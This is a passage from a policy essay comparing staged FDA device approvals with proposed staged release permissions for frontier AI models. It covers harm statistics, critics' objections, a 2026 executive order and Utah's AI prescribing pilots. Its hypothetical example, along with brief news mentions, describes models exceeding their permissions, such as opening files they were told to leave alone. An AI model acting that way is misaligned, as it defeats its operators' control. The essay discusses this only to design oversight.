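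Strong security is essential because anyone who stole the weights could bypass every later stage. For this reason, *Certified Safe* would have the regulator check security before training begins. Limiting the exposure of people who don't have accounts may be the hardest part of the device rules to reproduce.

#### Predicting later harm

An early stage with no serious harm limits how high the true rate of harm is likely to be, but does not show that it is zero. If none of a model's first 200 users suffers serious harm, a standard statistical rule puts the upper end of the 95% confidence range for the true rate at about 3 in 200, or 1.5%. At that rate, the model would seriously harm about 300 of 20,000 users.

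If none of the 20,000 were harmed, the upper limit would fall to 0.015%, which would still allow for about 300 harmed users out of 2 million. The same is true whenever a step multiplies the number of users by 100. Even if no one is harmed at one step, about 300 users could be harmed at the next. Smaller steps reduce that number but take longer.

The calculation assumes that later users resemble earlier ones, that harms occur independently, and that someone notices them. Vetted partners are unlikely to include many criminals, so an early stage is better at revealing accidents than deliberate misuse. It may also miss harms that arise when many systems interact. *Certified Safe* cites a 2010 incident in which trading algorithms briefly erased $1 trillion in stock value, which a trial with a few isolated traders might never have produced.

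Regulators can learn more from a small trial if they count warning signs as well as injuries. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA now approves drugs in some fields based mostly on surrogate endpoints, such as tumor growth, which researchers can measure sooner than deaths. For AI, a surrogate might be the number of times a model tries to exceed its permissions, whether or not it causes damage. Surrogates could work well for common failures, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that catastrophic AI risk has no well-established indicators.

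#### Stopping the next step

Developers sometimes stop a release themselves. IT之家 reports that OpenAI had shelved its latest model before Hinton's interview because tests raised concerns about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. Supporters of a required permission do not want to depend on every company making that choice while its competitors move ahead.

According to *Certified Safe*, drug companies voluntarily recall most of their dangerous products because keeping them on sale could ruin the company. An AI developer may have more to gain by continuing to sell an unsafe model, since much of the harm could fall on other people. *Certified Safe* therefore argues that the regulator should have a recall power like the one the FAA used in 2024, when it grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft until they could be inspected. Under a staged permission, the regulator would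 often have an easier task, because it could refuse to admit new users without taking the model away from people who already relied on it.

### An illustration with four stages

The stages, numbers and deadlines in the following hypothetical example do not come from any of the proposals above. A developer has built a hosted model that can write code and operate business software. The developer wants to give 200 users access, then 20,000, then 2 million, and finally everyone.

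Most elements of an investigational device exemption have a counterpart in this release, though some are much looser than others.

| Element of an IDE | Counterpart in the illustration |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | The developer |
| Investigators | Named staff at each early customer who supervise the model's use |
| Subjects | Users, and other people whom their use affects |
| Significant risk test | A test of dangerous capabilities that also considers harm to bystanders |
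| Report of prior investigations | All earlier test results, good and bad, and a record of internal use |
| Investigational plan | The users, permitted tools, monitoring methods and predicted failure rates for each stage |
| FDA approval | Written approval for each stage, with a decision due in 30 days |
| Ethics review | An independent panel that can refuse or halt the first two stages |
| Informed consent | Written agreement from users, and notice to their customers where possible |
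| Limits on promotion and price | No general advertising, and prices that only recover costs, until the third stage |
| Device records | Logs that link each use to an account and a version of the model |
| Reports of unanticipated effects | Reports of serious incidents and unexpectedly frequent near misses |
| Approval of major changes | New approval before the developer adds powerful tools or substantially retrains the model |
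| Treatment use | Earlier access for a hospital that urgently needs help to repair its software |

Consent is the weakest part of the analogy with medical devices, because people such as the bank customers described earlier could not realistically agree or refuse. The independent panel would have to consider their interests.

The device deadlines are also too slow, so this example replaces most of them with deadlines measured in hours. If the regulator misses its 30-day deadline, the model stays at its current stage, whereas most device studies would be allowed to proceed.

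| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Reporting duty | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 users at vetted organizations | Capability, safety and security tests, with outside red-teaming | Serious incidents within 24 hours, near misses every week | Pause all use after an unexpected serious harm, or if any failure occurs at more than twice its predicted rate |
| 20,000 identified customers | 30 days of data from the first 200 users, with every serious incident explained | Serious incidents within 24 hours, near misses every week by type of use | Admit no new users if a failure exceeds its predicted rate, and return to 200 users if its cause is still unknown after 7 days |
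| 2 million verified accounts | 60 days of data from the 20,000 customers, checked by outside evaluators, and proof that staff can detect misuse | Serious incidents within 24 hours, public totals every month | Return to 20,000 users after serious harm to bystanders, or if staff cannot keep misuse under control |
| Everyone, through hosted access | 90 days of data from the 2 million accounts, and a successful rehearsal of a withdrawal | Serious incidents within 24 hours, a new risk assessment every 3 months | Restrict or withdraw the model if the regulator finds an unreasonable risk |

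Publishing the weights would need a separate decision because it is irreversible.

Suppose the developer predicts that the model will exceed its permissions in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, perhaps by opening files it was told to leave alone. The first 200 users give it 50,000 tasks, so the developer expects about 5 such events, but the monitors count 40. None of them causes damage, but the developer has to pause the model because the rate is eight times what it predicted.

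The pause makes sense because the next stage would have a hundred times as many users. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of these failures would cause serious harm. The first 200 users would probably see no serious harm. At the same number of tasks per user, there would be about 4 serious harms among 20,000 users and 400 among 2 million. The developer retrains the model, repeats the safety tests and runs the first stage again. The regulator allows the move to 20,000 users only after the failure rate has fallen to the predicted level.

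### Why several decisions may be better than one

A regulator that can only approve or refuse a model makes its biggest decision when it knows least about how people will use the model. If the regulator in the illustration had relied on pre-release tests that missed the permission problem, it might have approved the model for everyone. If it had refused, it would have prevented the harm but learned nothing about how the model behaves in ordinary work, which it can learn by allowing 200 people to use the model.

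Stages also let the regulator ask for evidence in proportion to the number of people exposed to the model. An AI regulator could accept some uncertainty about a model with 200 supervised users that it would not accept about one with 2 million, as the FDA does with small device studies. Some people would get a useful model sooner than under a single demanding approval, while others would wait longer than if the developer could release it freely. The minimum periods in the illustration add up to six months, not counting the regulator's own time, and opponents regard such delays as a serious drawback.

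A series of decisions may also be easier to enforce honestly. A regulator that has only one chance to say no may hesitate to block a product on which a company has spent billions. Keeping the model at 20,000 users for another month is a milder step. The developer also has a reason to report problems promptly if hiding them could keep it from reaching the next stage. But the regulator could face growing pressure not to restrict the model once millions of customers depend on it.

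These advantages apply mainly to harms that grow with the number of users and that society can recover from. They do not apply to a model that could help one person cause a pandemic, since that person might be among the first 200 users. Anderljung and colleagues would not allow such a model to be deployed unless its developer could confidently control the risk. A staged permission would therefore need a strict test before the first stage, and the later stages could not make up for a weak initial test.

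## The case against a required permission, and for voluntary staging

Many opponents of a required permission object to giving officials the power to hold a model back, but accept testing frontier models and releasing them first to a few trusted users. The dispute intensified in the spring of 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering making developers prove advanced models safe before release, as drug companies must. The White House soon softened that position, but his remark prompted some of the fullest statements of the case against permission.

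### Delay to useful products

The critics' main objection is that people suffer while regulators deliberate. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the Substack newsletter Out of Control, gives the example of the beta blocker propranolol. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. By some estimates, this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

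Regulators also have a stronger incentive to avoid harmful approvals than harmful delays. The public blames the FDA when an approved drug injures someone, but few families learn that an earlier approval would have saved a relative. An AI regulator would probably face the same pressure toward caution. Because a frontier model could help with so many tasks, from reading medical scans to finding flaws in a hospital's software, holding one back might do more harm than delaying any single drug.

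Medical devices offer a way to test this argument. For many years, European certifiers called notified bodies required less evidence for high-risk devices than the FDA did, so companies often launched in Europe first.

Studies of approval dates have found that high-risk devices came later to the United States, but their estimates of the delay vary. *Evaluation of the medical device approval lag* (Dhavale, 2011) compared 135 devices and found an average lag of 21 months over about two decades. *Regulation and Access to Innovative Medical Technologies* (2012), by the consulting firm BCG, studied 172 devices that the FDA approved from 2000 to 2011 and found an average lag of 43 months and a median of 35. *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues, 2024) examined 230 devices that the FDA approved from 2013 to 2023. Companies had launched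 184 of them abroad first. For the 121 with a known date of foreign approval, the median wait for FDA approval was 5.1 years.

Some patients probably missed out on treatment. For example, a graft for repairing aneurysms in the chest reached the United States 44 months after it reached Europe. American doctors used about 12,000 of the grafts in the three years after approval, and BCG infers that a similar number of earlier patients could have had one.

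The lag was much shorter for lower-risk devices. An industry study included in Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim's systematic review, *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (2012), found an average lag of about three years for PMA devices and four months for 510(k) devices. By 2010 the 510(k) lag had shrunk to 18 days. Kramer and his coauthors caution that the study's methods were obscure and may have favored the industry's view.

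Only part of the lag came from waiting for an official decision. The median FDA review in Kadakia's sample took just under a year. BCG attributes 52% of its average 43-month lag to the period before FDA review, but its own figures put the share at about 60%, because review took 17 months longer in the United States than in Europe, which leaves almost 26 months for the earlier period. Some of that time reflects companies' own choices, but BCG also blames the investigational device exemption process. Companies complained that the FDA was slow to settle what data it wanted and sometimes asked for more later. The complaint matters for AI because a staged permission would copy this process.

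Approval also doesn't guarantee access, which can depend on whether insurers or health systems agree to pay. Gaffney (2012), in *Study*, describes an analysis by two FDA employees that counted the time until they did. By that measure, Americans got innovative high-risk devices about as soon as patients in the four largest European markets, or sooner. One implantable pacemaker took 14 months to be reimbursed in the United States, 38 in France and 73 in Italy. The FDA's staff had an interest in that conclusion, and the industry had an interest in the opposite one.

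Which region gets new devices first can change with the rules. Europe began applying stricter device rules in 2021. BCG's *For Cutting-Edge Innovations, the US Pulls Ahead of the EU* reports a survey in which 89% of companies said they would put US approval first from then on. An industry survey by MedTech Europe (2025) also found fewer companies choosing Europe for a first launch. This supports the critics' view that companies take new products where permission is easier to get.

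A wait can still be worthwhile if it produces useful information. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) tested this with data from 2004 to 2013 on coronary stents, small tubes that hold heart arteries open. European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average and American doctors among 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe 10 months earlier.

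But European doctors seemed to learn from the American trials. When a stent was in a US trial, their use of it became steadier and rose on average. Grennan and Town found no such pattern for other stents. They built a model to weigh the value of this information against the cost of trials and the delay to patients. In the model, the best policy required trials at least 16 months longer than Europe's and was statistically indistinguishable from existing US policy.

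That result seriously weakens the claim that a slower regulator must do more harm than good. But it covers only one type of device, and both regions already required evidence of safety, so the extra American trials mainly showed how well the stents worked. Grennan and Town also found that European doctors learned almost nothing from routine use, because nobody systematically linked stents to patients' outcomes. If monitoring after sale had been free and as informative as a trial, regulators could have allowed earlier sales and raised total welfare by an estimated 15 to 18 percent. Releasing an AI model early could bring a similar benefit, but only if someone collects data on the results of its use.

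### A process slower than the product

A stent trial can take years and still be useful because doctors may keep using the design for years afterward. *Out of Control* puts the life of an AI model at only 10 to 15 months. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro 2026) notes that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. According to the Cato Institute's *AI and Health Care*, medical software already suffers from a mismatch between review times and release cycles, because FDA review can take up to a year while AI companies release new models every few months.

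The research organization METR tracks how quickly models are improving mainly through their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about 21% during a 30-day wait. If the best model had a 20-hour time horizon when its developer applied for permission, the trend would put the best new model at about 24 hours by the time the answer came.

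| Wait | Growth in time horizon during the wait | Share of a 12-month life on the market |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 4% |
| 30 days | 21% | 8% |
| 90 days | 77% | 25% |
| 180 days | 212% | 49% |

The 180-day row matches the minimum periods in the four-stage illustration, though in that example a growing number of people would use the model throughout.

These figures depend on the doubling time, which seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves were much less certain. A 10% change in the 3.6-month figure would put growth over 30 days between about 19% and 23%. The reanalysis could not rule out the bias that would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more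 skilled people.

The 21% does not measure lost value, because a model doesn't get worse during the wait and a longer time horizon doesn't make a model proportionally more useful. If every model waited 30 days, the public would always be 30 days behind, and that gap would widen only if the rule also slowed development. Castro expects that it would, because delay and uncertainty discourage companies from trying new things.

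On these numbers, a single 30-day wait looks tolerable for most products, but repeating a six-month process in full after every retraining would be very hard to defend. Device law partly addresses this problem by letting makers of AI software get FDA approval for planned updates in advance, so they don't need a new decision each time. An AI regulator could do the same for routine retraining.

### Favoritism and capture

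Castro argues that once a company needs the government's permission to release a model, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones." He points to Anthropic's recent dispute with the Department of War. Officials would have had far more leverage if they could also have held up all the company's commercial releases. Stages could make this worse, because an official who disliked a company could stall it at any of several steps, and a few more weeks of review are easier to excuse than an outright refusal.

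Regulators may also come to serve the companies they oversee, which is known as regulatory capture. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) expects an approval agency to suffer from both capture and political retaliation. Companies that ask for regulation already attract suspicion. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." A company can profit from a rule and still be right about the danger, so the accusation doesn't settle whether the rule is good.

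Londoño also supplies much of the reply. He was writing after the government had used export controls against two Anthropic models, which surprised the industry. Companies had no public standard to meet and no formal way to appeal. He thinks this informal arrangement may be worse than an "FDA for AI", because a regime established by Congress would require officials to publish their reasons and let companies challenge them. He still considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but he wants Congress to write clear rules that apply only to significant risks.

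Device law already contains some of these protections. For example, it normally requires written reasons and a hearing before regulators withdraw an approval. Such procedures can't stop all favoritism, but they leave a record that courts and Congress can examine. Without a licensing law, officials may still pressure a company, and they may not have to explain why.

### Burdens on speech

American law mostly deals with harmful speech, such as fraud and defamation, after someone has published it. Castro sees AI models as closer to publishing than to pharmaceuticals. On that view, requiring official approval before release is a prior restraint, which the First Amendment generally forbids.

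Mark and Scher (2025) raise this worry too, even though *Governing AI R&D* sets out a legal framework for constraining dangerous AI. They classify restrictions on open release or API access as an administrative prior restraint. They think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that it likely protects text people generate with a language model as a tool. A government might therefore be able to treat the weights as non-speech and still face a challenge from people who want to use the model to write.

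A narrow rule would be easier to defend. The Cato Institute, commenting on an AI standards bill, recommends content-neutral requirements limited to a short list of catastrophic harms. A regulator could test whether a model can break into a power company's network without evaluating the opinions it expresses. Tests for political bias or misinformation would be much harder to defend.

Under the rule in the four-stage illustration, an official could also block a release by letting a deadline pass. The device rule usually treats a missed deadline as approval, which protects speech better but could let a dangerous model through because an office was short of staff.

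### Advantage to large firms and foreign rivals

*Out of Control* argues that startups, university labs and open-source developers can't afford the lawyers, lobbyists and delayed launches that large companies can. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* also warns about the cost of complying before release. For medical devices, Cato's *AI and Health Care* estimates that it costs a few hundred thousand dollars to bring the simplest 510(k) software to market, and tens of millions for a complex Class III device that needs clinical trials.

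Most small firms don't train frontier models, so a permission that covered only those models would spare them. For a company that spends billions of dollars on training, even tens of millions more for the permission would be a modest increase. The limits on early sales could matter more. In the illustration, a developer may charge only enough to recover its costs until the third stage. A large company could rely on income from its other products during those months, while a newcomer with one model might run out of money. The threshold could also discourage a growing company from building a model just powerful enough to need permission.

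Castro adds that other countries will keep producing frontier models, some with open weights that Americans can download. If a foreign model with the same dangerous abilities is already available, holding back an American one protects hardly anyone. But if American developers are several months ahead, staging their releases could give hospitals and software companies those months to repair their systems.

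### What a rule on release would leave out

Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, raises a separate objection in comments on the website of Encode, an AI advocacy group. She notes that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their own models internally. Barriers to release would not reduce those risks, and they would lengthen the period when a company has an advanced model that independent experts cannot examine.

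To meet this objection, a regulator could require permission earlier. *Certified Safe*, for example, proposes requiring authorization before training. A regulator could also demand a record of internal use and give outside researchers access during the first stage. A rule that governed only public release would not include either of these measures.

AEI also warns that official certification could create a false sense of security, since developers can't fully predict or eliminate errors even in their own models. This is a good argument against treating one set of tests as proof of safety, but a weaker one against stages, whose purpose is to find problems the tests missed.

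### The voluntary alternative in Executive Order 14409

Critics of permission generally want the government to examine models with the developers' consent. Castro would increase funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates frontier models. Out of Control supports voluntary testing, shared standards and early access for people who defend computer systems. President Trump's June order on frontier AI follows much the same approach. In the White House text, section 3 sets out these steps:

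1. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to design the voluntary framework.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with other officials.
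3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The arrangement must protect confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners. These organizations get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models.

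Section 3 and the device rules both have a 30-day period, but they are less alike than that suggests. The order requires no decision when the government's access ends. It also sets no minimum period for partner use, does not require partners to report harm, and requires no specific evidence before a developer opens the model to the public. Developers and agencies could agree on such terms themselves, but the order does not require them to.

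An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some industry officials wanted 14. According to the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The later version cut the period to 30 days and kept most of the rest the same. On METR's trend, that cut reduces growth during the wait from 77% to 21%. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the change a "minor win" for the industry and said companies still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

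Some objections to required permission also apply to voluntary staging. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified criteria, and that the public gets no chance to comment on them. The choice of partners could also give some companies an advantage over competitors. A bank that gets a powerful model months before its rivals can repair its software sooner and perhaps improve its products.

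The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the opposite weakness, that the framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in October 2026, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. The administration still describes its policy as cooperation. In September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

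Some members of Congress want to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release.

### Why developers might stage releases without a legal duty

A developer has practical reasons to start with a small release. A fault costs less to fix when 20 partners have found it than when millions of customers depend on the model. If the model is good at finding security flaws, early access lets software companies repair their products before attackers can use the model, and the developer avoids some of the blame for later attacks. The developer can also shorten a stage if it is learning nothing, or extend one if it has found a problem, without asking an agency to amend a permit.

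The law can encourage staging without requiring it. Ropes & Gray notes that a voluntary practice can become a standard of care, the level of caution expected of a responsible company. Suppose most developers let defenders use a new model for a month before general release, and one does not. If criminals then use that developer's model to shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers can ask why the company didn't follow the usual practice. Developers that participate can also work more closely with federal agencies on security, although the Congressional Research Service warns that they may face more probing questions about their training data and model design. Some developers may also hope that a good record of voluntary staging will persuade Congress not to require a license.

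These incentives are weakest when developers are competing closely, because a company about to lose customers to a rival may decide that it can't wait even a month. A legal duty would reduce the temptation to skip the wait among the firms it covered, because their competitors would have to wait too.

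## The case for licensing uses of AI instead of models

Supporters and opponents of required permission mostly argue about whether a company should need it to release a model. A third group would instead require a license for particular uses of a model, such as prescribing a drug or screening job applicants. A hospital product built on a frontier model would then need a license, but the model itself would not.

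The AI Now Institute, a research organization that is often critical of the AI industry, draws this argument from the FDA's experience. Its memo *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* summarizes a discussion among former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others, who did not agree on everything. It concludes that FDA methods are best suited to applications, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and does what its maker claims. A regulator of base models would have to identify every possible harm in advance, which the memo calls "potentially intractable". The institute's longer *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) repeats the argument but takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

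On the strict version of the case for licensing uses, staged permissions work only where a product has a stated use, a known population and a measurable outcome. A narrow product such as the heart-valve clip has all three. A general-purpose model has no single use, so nobody can list the people it will affect or name one result that would count as success.

A stated use also lets a regulator weigh benefits. AI Now points out that the FDA judges safety and effectiveness together, while AI policy has concentrated on harm. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 might be excellent for software that flags possible strokes and unacceptable for software that releases payments. A regulator that doesn't know the use can't judge whether that rate is acceptable.

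### The FDA's plan for generative AI devices

The FDA already licenses AI by use. According to MedTech Dive, it has authorized more than 1,000 AI devices, most of which do not use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a request for feedback that does not change policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

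Under the paper's approach, the FDA would evaluate the final product, configured as doctors or patients will use it, rather than the foundation model alone. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency as saying it needs new methods because a generative product may have too many possible inputs for reviewers to test a representative sample of inputs and outputs, as they do with ordinary software. Narrowing the use therefore reduces the difficulty AI Now sees in base models but does not eliminate it.

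The FDA's answer borrows from how medicine assesses doctors, who are never tested on every case they might meet. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through the FDA, describes the two steps in detail in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

The first step is benchmarking, in which the company runs the finished product through many test cases without involving patients. The paper lists ten things to test, including whether the product recognizes an emergency, stays within its intended use when a user tries to manipulate it, and works equally well for people with different accents. Refusing too many legitimate requests also counts as a failure.

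The second step is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five methods in rising order of rigor and patient exposure:

1. The company runs the product on records of past patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, the product works on live cases but its output does not affect care.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the product's handling of real cases.
5. The company runs a prospective study, sometimes with patients randomly assigned to groups.

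Shadow deployment is especially useful for staging because it tests the product in real conditions with almost no risk to patients. A company could similarly test an AI model that approves refunds, logging the model's decisions for a month while employees keep making the real ones. This would be much harder with a general-purpose assistant, because a shadow trial needs a human decision to compare with each output.

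How much evidence a company needs would depend on two scales. The first measures how independently the product acts, from giving information to directing someone to act, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The second measures how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low on the second scale, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though both products only provide information. Similarly, software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep poses less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A company cannot lower a product's ranking by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction.

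The scales could help an AI regulator decide how many stages a use needs, but the boundaries are vague. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not said how the scheme relates to the three existing device classes or how much testing each combination of scores would require. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but warns that companies will design around sharp category lines. The Chamber also wants the FDA to test specific tasks instead of general "competency", which would bring the scheme closer to licensing by use.

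The FDA also does not say which generative AI functions count as devices, which could weaken licensing by use. One company might sell an acne adviser and go through FDA review, while another sells a general assistant that answers the same questions but makes no medical claims. A license tied to the stated use would burden the first company and might not cover the second, although patients could rely on both products.

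### When the supplier changes the model

A company that licenses a narrow product may not control the model inside it. Imagine that an acne adviser runs on a model that another company hosts, and passes every benchmark in October. In November the host updates the model to improve its coding, and the adviser begins to omit warnings about pregnancy, even though the license holder has changed nothing.

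Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the options the FDA is considering for such changes. The least strict would require the device company only to document the change in its own quality records. A middle option is the advance approval of planned updates that device law already allows. The strictest would require FDA authorization before the company uses the new version. The agency is also asking how a device company should find out that its supplier has changed something, perhaps through contract terms or technical checks. Innolitics recommends that companies negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and to be notified of changes.

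The FDA has also suggested a voluntary master file, in which a model developer would give the agency confidential information about its model. Device companies could then refer to the file in their own applications. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA what is in its capsules without telling the drug company. The file would not authorize the model for any use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device company would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

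Few developers may submit a voluntary file, since the FDA itself acknowledges that they have little incentive to disclose. Licensed products would also depend on their suppliers' models, so a single update from a large supplier could alter hundreds of products on the same day, and each license holder would see only the effects on its own. AI Now's minimum demand, compulsory documentation of base models, addresses the shortage of information but would not by itself stop a bad update.

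### Evidence gathered after use begins

The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorization in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would save money under this trade, strongly favors it because a study before sale tests one version at one time, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful, pointing out that the FDA has been reluctant to use similar flexibility it offered before and that the monitoring requirements may need new legal authority.

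The FDA already offers a version of this trade in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), which it announced in December 2025. Makers of digital health devices can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorization and the investigational device rules, while they collect and report data from real use. The pilot works alongside a Medicare program that pays for improvements in chronic conditions. The FDA planned to choose up to 10 manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

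TEMPO fits the case for licensing uses well. Each device has a stated purpose, doctors know who their patients are, and outcomes such as blood pressure are easy to measure. But the pilot limits the number of manufacturers rather than the number of patients, so it controls exposure less directly than an early feasibility study does.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has taken a more exploratory approach with its AI Airlock, launched in 2024. The agency works with developers and the health service to find out what evidence should be required for AI medical devices. The first products included software that summarizes radiology findings and software that predicts risks for people with chronic lung disease. Taking part does not authorize a product for sale, so the Airlock is more a way for regulators to learn than a stage of release.

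Recalls suggest that early clinical evidence still matters. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel et al., *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) examined 950 FDA-authorized AI-enabled devices. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorization. Wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common cause. Recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation.

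The study does not prove that validation would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps partly because more people used their products and noticed faults. Still, many failures appeared quickly and involved errors that a trial of a narrow device could measure. This is a reason to keep some clinical testing before wide use, even if later monitoring improves greatly.

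### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than the FDA in letting AI act in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one product from one company for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene.

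In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health diagnoses mild acne and prescribes treatment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before it takes effect. After that, a physician reviews decisions afterward until the 500th prescription. Physicians then check a weekly sample.

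Suppose the software prescribes tretinoin, an acne cream, after overlooking a patient's pregnancy. If this is the 80th patient, a physician can stop the prescription before it goes out. If it is the 300th, the physician would learn of the mistake only afterward, and could tell the patient to stop using the cream. If it is the 3,000th, the decision might go unreviewed unless it fell into the sample or the patient reported a problem.

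The limits on the product keep the harm from such mistakes fairly low. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the software may prescribe only certain creams and gels, and it must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time. The company must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours, and the pilot then returns to full physician review, much as the model in the four-stage illustration can be restricted to 200 users again.

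The state describes stricter stages for this type of pilot than Bruce does. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move on only after the software's decisions match the physicians' in at least 95% of cases and the software has missed no mandatory stop across hundreds of cases. Physicians then review decisions weekly, and in the long run they audit at least 10% each month. The binding terms are in the company's safety protocol, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) incorporates as a schedule.

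| Pilot or rule | First step | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, as Bruce describes it | Physician approves the first 100 prescriptions | Review afterward up to the 500th, then weekly samples |
| State's general rule for diagnosis and treatment pilots | Two physicians approve every prescription | At least 95% agreement and no missed stops, then weekly review, then monthly audits of at least 10% |
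| Doctronic's prescription renewals | Physician approves every renewal | After 250 renewals in a medication group, and with state approval, the software can send renewals in that group directly to a pharmacist |
| Another Utah prescription pilot | Physician reviews 250 requests in advance, with over 98% agreement needed | Review of the next 1,000 afterward, with over 99% agreement needed, then monthly samples |

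The numbers in the last row come from a briefing by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

A target can look more demanding than it is when few cases test it. If only 5 of the first 100 acne patients should trigger a mandatory stop, and the software catches all 5, the true rate of missed stops could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Regulators could get a better estimate by adding simulated patients who should all trigger a stop. A random 10% audit has a 90% chance of missing any one bad prescription, but it has about a 90% chance of catching an error at least once if the error is repeated in 22 prescriptions.

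The acne pilot is too new to have produced useful results. More is known about Doctronic, whose software has renewed existing prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

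Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the company's first five months of data, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. According to TechTarget, the software referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians therefore disagreed with about 6 or 7 renewals that the software would have allowed in every 100 requests. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent evaluation.

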